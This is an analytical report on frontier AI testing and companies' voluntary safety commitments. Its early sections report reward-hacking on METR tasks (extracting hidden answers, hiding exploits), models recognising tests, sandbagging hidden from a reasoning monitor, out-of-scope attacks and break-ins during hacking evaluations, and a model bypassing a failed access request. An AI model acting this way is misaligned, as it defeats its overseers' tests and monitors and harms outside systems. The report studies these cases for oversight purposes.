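The people who make these decisions depend on measurements, and one of the best-known measurements broke down in June 2026, when METR (2026) tried to measure the "50% time horizon" of GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes in half of its attempts.

METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In another, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the final tests.

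When METR counted cheating as failure, as it usually does, the model's time horizon was 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours. Excluding the attempts in which the model cheated gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

Each rule is defensible. A model that steals the answer hasn't shown that it can solve the problem, so it seems fair to fail it. But breaking into a protected file is itself a worrying skill, and the model might have solved the problem without cheating if it had found no shortcut. Leaving out the attempts avoids both assumptions, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

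METR still judged that Sol's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of other leading models, and that Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) placed Sol below even the High level. These conclusions may well be right, but no one could have drawn them from the time horizon.

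Choosing a scoring rule after seeing the results can make a dangerous model more likely to pass. Suppose three defensible rules each have an independent 20% chance of wrongly passing such a model. A judge who commits to one rule in advance will pass it 20% of the time. A judge who sees all three results and picks the most lenient will pass it about 49% of the time, because the chance that all three rules fail it is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. Even an honest judge can do this by finding the argument for the lenient rule slightly more convincing each time.

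Real scoring rules use the same test data, so their mistakes tend to coincide. If the three rules always made the same mistakes, the dangerous model would pass only 20% of the time, even if the judge always picked the most lenient rule. But a judge who always picked the strictest rule would hold back a safe model 49% of the time if each rule had an independent 20% chance of failing it. Choosing the rule before the test avoids both problems, and OpenAI's indicative thresholds partly do this. But METR also had a standard rule, and it didn't trust the number that rule produced.

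Companies also differ in how they combine individual answers into an overall result. In simulated conversations about mental health, OpenAI reports the share of a model's messages that comply with its policy. Anthropic recommends failing a model if it gives an inappropriate response at any point in the conversation, Kumari reports. A model that broke the rules at random in 2% of its messages would be 98% compliant by the first measure but would fail about a third of 20-message conversations by the second.

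Another AI model often grades the answers, which introduces more errors. According to Kumari, Anthropic cautions that such a grader might pass a dangerous answer simply because it comes with a warning.

### Models that recognise tests

Tests of a model's behaviour are useful only if the model would behave much the same when it isn't being tested, which is becoming harder to assume. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined a near-final version of Astra and found signs of test awareness in its reasoning in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same setting. At Astra's highest setting, the figure was 50.6%. OpenAI reports in the system card that, partly for this reason, Apollo did not consider Astra's low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence either way.

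The damage can be much worse than these percentages suggest. If a model passes 1,000 independent test runs without failing, a tester can normally say with 95% confidence that its true failure rate is below about 0.3%. But if the model recognises half of the tests and always behaves well in those, only the other 500 runs are informative, and the limit rises to 0.6%. If it recognises 99% of them, only ten runs are informative, the tester doesn't know which ten, and the limit rises to 26%.

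This affects outside evaluators as much as developers, because it depends on whether the test looks like a test. Outsiders may write less familiar tests, but they often have less realistic material than a company that can draw on its own users' conversations.

Recognising a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute) gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulated environment that seemed to have internet access. Without instructions on whether it could use the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacked only because it correctly believed the targets were fake, it might leave real ones alone. The institute was not ready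 to assume this, because in earlier incidents other developers' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going out of bounds.

Testers try to address this by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. But OpenAI found that Astra has much more control over what it writes there than Sol had. When the company told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide it, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if it tried to underperform in secret. Such underperformance would also undermine the capability tests, since a model that hides an ability can appear to be below a threshold it has crossed.

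Astra was following instructions in that experiment, and it did not hide its reasoning in this way when OpenAI only told it that a monitor was reading. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, says there is fairly strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks to pursue long-term goals. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, warns in the same article that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in situations where they believe nobody is watching. They can both be right, because Mallen is describing today's models and Selsam is talking about whether the tests will keep working.

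More realistic tests help because models are less likely to recognise them as tests. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its own employees had given to earlier models and replayed the last step of each with Sol and with Astra. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra. Astra showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of these runs, far less often than in Apollo's tests. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is some of the better evidence that Astra's behaviour had improved, although OpenAI could exclude only the tasks where a model wrote down its suspicion.

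### Tests that reached real systems

Testing a model's full ability can itself be dangerous. To see how well a model can hack, testers give it tools, tell it to attack a target and often switch off the safeguards that would make it refuse. The isolation of the test environment is then the main protection for everyone else.

In July 2026, that isolation failed at OpenAI. Agents working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking challenges, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Astra was not involved. According to OpenAI, later tests suggested that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident, but the ExploitGym evaluation was designed to run without them. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations.

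In these cases, testing caused the harm it was supposed to help prevent. A decision about release can therefore come too late, because a model can do damage while the company is still gathering evidence for that decision. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the incident as a reason to strengthen safeguards at every stage of training. The company paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, tightened the isolation of its test environments, and began requiring models like Astra to pass tests of their behaviour before employees could use them.

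The break-in also led OpenAI to design a new test. It took the hardest ExploitGym challenges and planted a second target, which the model had no permission to attack, in the surrounding infrastructure. Sol, without its usual safeguards, mounted a substantial attack on this second target 55.4% of the time. Astra never did, and it solved the real challenge 1.3% of the time. OpenAI cautions that the test covered only two planted services during unusually hard challenges, and that Astra's result doesn't prove it would respect every boundary elsewhere.

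### GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. The framework does not set a score for either condition.

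The evidence was strong but not conclusive. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but it may have memorized some of the flaws during training. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 flaws that became public more recently, and Astra again did much better than Sol. During that test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

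In expert-led tests, Astra took 29 hours to break into a widely used browser. The experts then realised that their copy lacked some of the normal protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to break into the official release. It also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. But these two systems do not amount to "many". Irregular, a security firm that tested Astra for OpenAI, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

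On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the threshold, which committed the company to stronger safeguards. A company that wanted to avoid that commitment could have found a reason here to conclude that the model was still below the threshold.

Under the April 2025 framework, OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI also said it expected to update the framework before any model reached this level. On 18 August, when Astra was already under suspicion, the company said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

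After the two-week pause, OpenAI continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls and held back some larger training runs for future versions of Astra. It restarted a large one on 28 August. Four days later, in the same announcement that put Astra at the Critical level, OpenAI said that the model's safeguards were good enough for release. It said the safeguards must robustly prevent malicious users from developing attacks on hardened critical systems, and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes on its own, but it did not give a pass mark for either requirement. OpenAI defined the requirements, built the safeguards and judged them sufficient within a few weeks.

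OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and the company's leadership then determined that the safeguards were sufficient. Both relied on the internal Safeguards Report. The public system card includes a summary of that report, without the details that might help attackers. The card is long and often unflattering, and it includes outside evaluators' findings, but readers can't check the final judgement against the full evidence.

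Astra's safeguards were an argument for releasing it. It resisted jailbreaks much better than Sol, and OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of approved testers. In OpenAI's tests, the version with standard access completed 2.4% of requests to create a demonstration exploit, compared with 92% for the version intended for approved defenders.

The case is weaker on what Astra might do on its own. OpenAI reports that it has become substantially less able to monitor Astra by reading its reasoning. It decided to release the model anyway because its alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as its developers intend, showed that Astra was more likely than Sol to respect restrictions. But these results are informative only if Astra behaves the same way when it doesn't suspect a test, and reading its reasoning is one of the main ways to check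 that. If the reasoning becomes less informative, the test results become less reassuring. The replayed employee tasks support OpenAI's conclusion, but they also rely on a monitor that reads the model's reasoning.

### Claude Opus 5.5 between two thresholds

Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5, which it launched on 22 September, had reached the company's threshold for known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) but not its threshold for novel ones (CB-2).

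The second finding is harder to support. CB-1 is about help for novices, which a company can measure in a trial with volunteers. CB-2 is about doing the work of leading specialists. Few of them will be available for a trial, and nobody has an answer key for a weapon that hasn't been made. A mistake on the second finding would also do more harm, because a company that wrongly decides a model is below a threshold may leave out safeguards it needs, which is worse than adding unnecessary ones.

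OpenAI drew a similar line for Astra, rating it High in biology but not Critical. On one of the four Critical-level tests, the model had to predict which bat coronaviruses could enter the cells of various mammals. The best score was 0.45, far below the threshold of 0.75. On another, which involved altered versions of a virus used to deliver gene therapy, Astra scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. If the experts had set that threshold at 0.5, both Astra and Sol would have passed the test. OpenAI expects to change the methods and thresholds as it learns more.

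### The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On 28 September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved the model, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

The problem was therefore what the model tended to do, not just how capable it was. This fits OpenAI's position on the earlier Astra that good behaviour is the main protection against a model acting on its own, and monitoring is only a second layer. But the earlier model had not behaved perfectly either. One of the 34 serious flags in the replayed employee tasks was for a case in which Astra went directly into a database to make a change after a normal request for access failed. OpenAI released the earlier model and held back the later one, and the *Preparedness Framework* does not set a rate of overstepping at which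 a release must stop.

A decision to hold back a model is harder for outsiders to study than a release. Developers publish system cards with the models they release, so there may be no public record of the tests that a withheld model failed.

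## How companies report their own compliance

The Seoul commitments call for two kinds of public report. The first is a safety framework, which was due before the Paris summit of February 2025. The second is a series of updates, under paragraphs VII and VIII, on how the company is keeping its promises and involving outsiders. The commitments don't require a separate report on each model, and they set no date or format for the updates, so a company can use a revised framework, a web page or a blog post.

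System cards contain most of the detail, but some companies also keep a page about their pledges. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* describes the company's practices and notes which pledges they relate to, including Seoul. It gives regular evaluations, threat modelling and red-teaming as examples of risk assessment techniques the company "may employ". Readers have to check a given model's system card to find out whether Anthropic used one of them on that model.

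*New voluntary commitments*, a May 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, praised the Seoul pledge as more real than almost any other kind of commitment. But it complained that people paid almost no attention to what the existing safety frameworks said, or to whether the companies followed them.

### Who published a framework

The promise to publish a framework is the easiest to check. According to METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, twelve signatories had done so by December 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that the other eight failed to honour their commitment. The eight include all three Chinese signatories, MiniMax, 01.ai and Zhipu (now Z.ai).

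Of the eight, IBM published a summary of its existing governance practices, and Samsung released a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR counts neither as a framework for severe risks. It lists nothing for the other six, which are Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and the three Chinese companies.

At least two of these gaps remained in mid-2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June, records that Mistral and Z.ai had signed in Seoul but had not published a framework sixteen months after the deadline. The index doesn't cover the other six companies.

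Nine of the eleven American signatories published a framework, compared with three of the nine from other countries (Cohere, G42 and Naver). Besides Chinese companies, the signatories that did not publish one included companies from France, the United Arab Emirates and South Korea, whose government co-hosted the summit.

The promise to publish a framework did not exempt companies that trail the leaders. Such a company might argue that it has no frontier model for a framework to cover, which is partly justified because the pledge leaves that judgement to the company. But it could still have written a short document describing what it would do if it caught up. METR has drafted an example framework for "pre-frontier" AI.

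A company may also have a framework that the public can't see. Mistral has signed the European Union's Code of Practice, which requires signatories to give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, as Stelling and colleagues note. If Mistral has done that for its most capable models, the AI Office may be able to read a framework that the company promised in Seoul to make public.

### The Midas Project's tracker

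The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, divides the pledge into five components in its Seoul Tracker and gives each company a letter grade. The grades reflect the quality of the written commitments and, where there is evidence, how the company has carried them out.

The Midas Project reported on the original sixteen signatories on 19 February 2025, nine days after the date it treated as the deadline. Ten of them had not publicly fulfilled every component. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six companies received an F. The group found the risk thresholds vague and incomplete across all the companies, though it praised OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for addressing biological weapons, cyberattacks and deceptive models.

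Meta was among the ten, even though it had published a framework that month. In it, Meta promised to protect its most dangerous models from theft only as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable". A reader might accept this as a plan for managing severe risk, since no company can promise the impossible, or might object that the promise could never oblige Meta to do anything expensive, because Meta alone decides what is commercially practicable.

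The tracker's grades depend on such judgements. They also combine whether a company did what it promised with how good that promise was. A company that published a poor framework by the deadline could get a worse grade than one that published a good framework after it.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best-known dispute about a signatory's reporting concerns Google. On 25 March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model without publishing a model card, its name for a system card. Within days, it opened the model to all users of the free Gemini app. In early April, Tulsee Doshi, a Google product director, told TechCrunch that the company had already tested the model for safety and would publish the card once the model was no longer experimental.

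Google published a short model card with little about dangerous capabilities on 16 April, 22 days after the release. A fuller account of the tests followed on 28 April, 34 days after the release.

That August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. The signatories objected that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without details of its safety tests. The later documents mentioned outside testers without naming them, they added, so the public couldn't tell whether the UK's AI Security Institute had tested the model. Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that the institute and others rigorously check its models. It told TIME that the institute had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the public release.

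Google has a good defence on timing under the Seoul text. Paragraph I requires a company to assess risks before deployment, and Google says it did. Paragraph VII requires public reporting but sets no date. The complaint about unnamed testers is stronger, because paragraph VIII commits companies to explain how outsiders, including governments, are involved in assessing risk. A statement that unnamed third parties took part explains very little, though the pledge doesn't specify how much detail is needed.

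Google had made a more specific promise to the White House in 2023, when it and six other companies agreed to publish reports on all significant new models more powerful than those on the market at the time, including its own PaLM 2. Gemini 2.5 Pro was clearly such a model. That promise had no deadline either, but a report published a month after a model's release can't help users, officials or researchers object beforehand.

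The "experimental" label matters more than the delay, because if a company can postpone its report by calling a model experimental while offering it free to the public, the company controls when it has to report. No one had the authority to decide whether the label justified the delay.

### How other pledges handle reporting

Other voluntary pledges also leave the writing to the companies. They differ mainly in whether the companies have to answer the same questions.

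| Pledge | Who writes the report | Who checks it | What follows a false report |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (2023) | Each company, in its own format | No official body | No penalty in the pledge |
| G7 Hiroshima code of conduct (2023) | Each company, using a common questionnaire | Readers of the published answers | Possible damage to its reputation |
| Chinese industry commitments (2024, updated 2025) | Each company | No public checker | No penalty in the pledge |
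| New Delhi commitments (2026) | Each company, from its own data | No named checker | No penalty in the pledge |

The 2023 White House commitments are separate from the accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026. The 2023 document is three pages long and contains eight promises, on subjects from red-teaming to research on society's problems. Only one, on public reporting, requires companies to publish what they do. The document sets no penalty for a false report, but the Federal Trade Commission might act against an American company that makes a misleading public statement. The same untested argument might apply to the Seoul commitments.

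The Hiroshima code comes from the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies. Since February 2025, companies have been able to report on how they follow it through a questionnaire run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. The questions cover seven areas, including risk assessment, security and incident management, and the OECD publishes every answer in full. All companies get the same questions, so readers can compare their answers and see when a company has avoided a question. The OECD also published a report comparing the answers in September 2025. The Seoul commitments have no equivalent questionnaire.

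But a company that doesn't want to be compared can choose not to file a report. Of the six companies in the Future of Life Institute's index that are based in G7 countries, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had filed substantive reports by June 2026, while Meta, xAI and Mistral had filed none. Companies have not signed the Hiroshima code in the way they signed the Seoul commitments, so a company that doesn't report is hard to accuse of breaking its word.

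In China, seventeen companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed the "Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments" in December 2024 under a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to assess models before releasing them and to keep testing them afterwards. An updated version in July 2025 added a promise to assess more thoroughly how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields", and five more companies signed it. DeepSeek has never joined the Seoul commitments, but it has made a similar promise in China.

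Developers publish little of their testing. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey by Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety in China, which found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for hacking ability and self-replication but has not released the results. Chinese regulators receive some information that the public doesn't, because many providers must register their models and pass a security assessment before release. Those assessments mostly concern content and social harms rather than catastrophes.

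In the New Delhi commitments, made at India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026, companies promised to share anonymised statistics on how people use AI and to improve testing across languages and cultures. Reports on these promises may help economists and people who speak languages that AI companies neglect, but they won't show whether a model is too dangerous to release.

### Testing the White House promises

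The White House commitments have been checked most systematically. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen companies that had signed by July 2024. It divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the pledge. These include whether the company reports its models' limitations and whether it has a programme to detect insider threats.

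The researchers then looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports. Two of them independently scored every company on every indicator and agreed on 363 of the 480 judgements (75.6%). The whole team discussed the rest, and attributes much of the disagreement to the promises' vague wording, such as "advancing privacy" and "protecting children".

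The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, having met 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off date. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

Fourteen of the sixteen companies got full marks on the promise to label AI-generated images and sound, but eight of those fourteen had nothing to label because they made no models that produce either. Leaving out those eight companies' scores on the four labelling indicators lowers the overall average from 53% to about 50%.

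Companies scored worst on securing model weights, where eleven of the sixteen got zero. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their detailed results. The lower figure must be correct. With three indicators for each company, there were 48 possible points, so an average of 22.9% would require 11 points in total. But only five companies scored anything and none got full marks, so they could have earned at most two points each, or ten in total.

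Even the correct figure measures what companies disclose, which may be less than what they do. A company that guards its weights well may have good reasons not to describe how. Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever they found too little public evidence, and they acknowledge that companies may have kept promises without saying so. They think most companies could disclose more without weakening their security, because for each security indicator, at least one company had disclosed enough to meet it.

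The scoring could also be too generous. Companies received credit for a constructive step even if their other actions undermined it. Meta, for example, received the point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some sexual exploitation.

On the promise to share information, all sixteen companies met the indicator for joining a forum, because all had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Only two, OpenAI and Anthropic, met the indicator for sharing non-public information with the government, because they had signed agreements giving the institute direct access to their models.

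In 2024, MIT Technology Review had asked the first seven signatories directly what they had done, and six replied. The magazine found progress on red-teaming, watermarks and safety research, but less on information sharing and public reporting. Wang and colleagues reached broadly similar conclusions. They recommend that future pledges state what evidence would show that a company has kept each promise, and that companies publish a report on each one, for example six months after signing.

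### SaferAI's scores for the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored the twelve published Seoul frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, giving a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores. Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

A hypothetical company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median. At least one real company had already made each of these commitments, so the others can't easily claim that the commitments are impossible.

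| Area | Median score | Best existing practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Governance raises the combined score considerably. The other three areas average 47%, so even a company that copied all its rivals' best technical commitments would fall well short of SaferAI's standard. On governance, seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit, and only Anthropic described in detail a role similar to that of an executive risk officer.

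Stelling and colleagues accept that the field's newness may explain some of the low scores, but they conclude that current frameworks are more useful for helping companies develop their own risk management than for helping others hold them to account. Many important commitments, including the decision to pause development, rely on phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate", so an outsider would have trouble showing that a company had broken them.

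SaferAI grades companies' documents rather than their conduct. Its scores depend on the graders' judgement, but it publishes their reasons, so readers can dispute any score.

SaferAI is also not entirely independent. It developed the risk management approach behind the criteria, so a company that manages risk well in some other way might lose points. Campos (2025), who founded SaferAI and is one of the study's authors, says in a talk, *The EU Code of Practice*, that SaferAI co-wrote G42's framework. SaferAI had therefore helped write the framework of one of the twelve companies it graded. This doesn't show that G42's score was wrong, and Anthropic came first, not G42, but SaferAI's past work for G42 deserves as much scrutiny as a company's assessment of itself.

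### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, grades the companies more broadly. The Summer 2026 edition of its index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, from tests for dangerous capabilities to whistleblower protection. The institute's staff gathered public evidence and sent each company a survey, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded the companies in the areas they knew best. The institute averaged their grades in each area, then averaged the area scores to get an overall score on a scale where an A is worth 4 points.

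| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Safety framework | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | D- |

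A company's grade for its safety framework may partly reflect the laws of the country it works in. Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral have not published frameworks. Mistral received an F, but Z.ai and Alibaba each received a D-, only slightly below xAI's D. The institute says the ratings for Z.ai and Alibaba largely reflect the Chinese regulatory environment.

Small differences in the overall scores mean little. Each expert chose how much weight to give each indicator. If all seven experts graded every area, one who graded a company a full letter higher throughout would raise its score by about 0.14. Each expert had more influence in areas that fewer of them graded. Alibaba's D- and xAI's F are 0.22 apart. The gap between Anthropic and Mistral is more than ten times as large, which is too large for any single expert to have produced.

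The institute has its own position in the debate. In the release that accompanied the grades, its chair, Max Tegmark, said AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Two of the 37 indicators reward agreement and cooperation with the institute. One is whether a company has endorsed a 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad agreement that it is safe. The other is whether the company answered the institute's survey. A company could reasonably reject the ban and ignore the survey while testing its models well, although the experts could give these two indicators little weight.

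The index and the SaferAI study are also not fully independent of each other. For the section on safety frameworks, the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and some evidence that SaferAI supplied, though its own experts did the grading. This makes it less surprising that both put Anthropic first. The Midas Project also put Anthropic first, while Wang and colleagues placed Anthropic second to OpenAI. The order of the leading companies changes little between assessments, but Anthropic's result ranges from 34% to 80% depending on what the graders require.

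The index's evidence also ends in early June 2026, before the public learned of the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and before the release of GPT-6 Astra.

The institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. This limitation applies even to whether companies follow their Seoul frameworks. The index describes Anthropic's framework as "substantially implemented", meaning that most of its policies and safeguards are fully in place, and cites Anthropic's own survey answer. It also describes Meta's framework as "substantially implemented", and says that implementation is in progress at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. None of the four entries shows which safeguards are still missing.

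## How companies change their own rules

Under the preamble to the Seoul commitments, a company's approach to meeting them "may evolve in the future" because the science is still developing, provided that the company announces the change and gives its reasons. The commitments set no deadline for the announcement and don't require anyone outside the company to approve the change.

It is unclear how much a company may change in this way, and no one has the authority to settle the question. The preamble refers to companies' approaches as detailed in all eight paragraphs, including paragraph IV, which contains the promise not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguards can keep its risk below the threshold. A loose reading would let a company drop even that promise if it explained why, while a strict reading would let it change only how it keeps the promise.

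Companies revise their frameworks often. xAI issued at least four versions between February 2025 and June 2026. Google DeepMind lists four on its website, the first from 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul commitments. Anthropic went from version 3.0 to version 3.4 in less than five months.

### xAI: from "would" to "may"

xAI (2025) published its first version in February 2025 as a draft and planned to update it within three months. The next version came six months later. Stelling and colleagues, who were scoring the companies' frameworks at the time, compared the two and found that xAI had replaced "would" with "may" in many places and dropped its promise of outside testing for safeguards. The table adds the version of June 2026.

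| Subject | February 2025 (draft) | August 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imminent threat of serious harm | "Would immediately notify" law enforcement | "May notify" law enforcement if xAI finds it warranted | Will send incident reports to authorities where the law requires it |
| System that makes a catastrophe more likely | Would shut it down temporarily | May shut it down temporarily | May shut it down temporarily |
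| Testing of safeguards by outside red teams | Promised | Not promised | Not promised |
| Numerical limits | Placeholders with example figures | Answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions; dishonest less than half the time on a test of lying | None |
| Link between test results and release | Safeguards are adequate "only if" results are within the limits | The need for some safeguards "may depend" on results | xAI "will only proceed" if it finds the risks acceptable |

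The February promises required little of xAI, because they applied only to models it had not begun to develop. The August version covered the models xAI was selling, and a company is likely to word its promises more cautiously once it has to act on them.

Some of the limits in xAI's February draft also needed fixing. The draft gave an example limit for each of six tests of dangerous knowledge and skill, and every limit was below the score it gave for comparison. On a test of practical virology, for instance, the example limit was 15%, but the best models already scored 35.4%. Because the limits applied to models with their safeguards on, an equally capable model would have had to refuse many questions to pass. In August, xAI instead measured how often its model answered restricted questions about biology and chemistry, which tests more directly whether the safeguards work.

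So part of xAI's August revision looks like learning. But nothing xAI could have learned about testing models explains why it dropped its promises to alert the police immediately and to let outsiders test its safeguards. xAI may still have done both without promising to. It did report in August that independent assessors had tested its models' hacking skills.

The June 2026 revision is also mixed. In 2025, xAI relied on its models' basic refusals to prevent cyberattacks because it judged the models less skilled than a human professional. By June 2026, xAI acknowledged that frontier models could give attackers meaningful help and described filters and monitoring as further protection. It also promised a full risk assessment of its frontier models at least once a year. But it removed both numerical limits and the names of its tests. The limit on dishonesty was so lenient that its removal hardly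 matters, but the 1-in-20 limit was a real constraint that an outsider with the right questions could have checked. The June document has no change log explaining why xAI removed either limit.

### Google DeepMind: looser, then partly tighter

*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) presented version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework as covering more kinds of risk and refining the company's risk assessment. Stelling and colleagues found that it was also less precise than version 2.0. Version 2.0 had a threshold for models that substantially speed up AI research and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example, while version 3.0 refers only to "historical rates". Google DeepMind also merged two cyberattack thresholds that had numerical benchmarks into one without them, and replaced the names of three councils that oversaw decisions with the phrase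 "appropriate governance function".

Removing the number from Google DeepMind's threshold only makes the threshold harder to apply. If the company had concluded that a doubling was the wrong threshold, it could have published a better figure. It also removed the councils' names, which have nothing to do with the science of AI risk. The company may have reorganised the councils, but it could then have named their successors.

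In April 2026, Google DeepMind tightened several rules in version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework. It introduced "tracked capability levels", which trigger an assessment and safeguards before a model reaches the more dangerous "critical" levels. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, the company also raised its security standard for misuse risks, adding protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal or other non-state groups. It also added a section on governance structure.

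A smaller edit, Google DeepMind's removal of the words "for example", may matter as much. Under version 3.0 of its rules, the company would accept a model's risk "if, for example," certain conditions were met, which left room to accept it on other grounds. In version 3.1, the conditions read as requirements.

Another edit gives Google DeepMind more freedom over its "alert thresholds", which are meant to warn it before a model reaches a critical level. Under version 3.0, if a model triggered an alert while still far from that level, the company might add more tests. Version 3.1 also lets it respond by "updating the alert threshold", provided it judges the risk acceptable and the model still far from the critical level. Adjusting a threshold that triggers too early is reasonable, but the company itself decides both whether the alert was premature and where to set the new threshold.

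### Anthropic: a weaker promise with reasons

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it removed its commitment to pause even if no other company did from version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Stelling and colleagues note that Anthropic published extensive reasoning for the change, which xAI and Google DeepMind had not done for the revisions the researchers compared. The researchers cite this as evidence that companies can revise their frameworks more openly.

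Anthropic therefore followed the Seoul preamble on how a company should change its approach. Whether it also kept to paragraph IV depends on which reading of the preamble is right and on what Anthropic would do with a model it could not make safe. Giving reasons doesn't strengthen a weakened promise, but it lets outsiders see that the promise is weaker and argue about it.

### OpenAI: new rules during a decision

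On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework*. It was still applying the existing version, and already suspected that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. At that level, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI released Astra about two weeks after the announcement.

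OpenAI had good reason to rewrite its rules, because the existing ones had not prevented the break-in at Hugging Face in July. But it also had a commercial reason to soften them, because they became much more demanding once a model was rated Critical. An outsider will need to compare the old and new texts closely and read OpenAI's explanation to judge which reason had more influence.

OpenAI has stricter rules for changing its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the separate document it wrote to meet legal requirements. It must present important changes to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of its Irish subsidiary for oversight. It must also publish a change log that gives its reasons within 30 days of the update.

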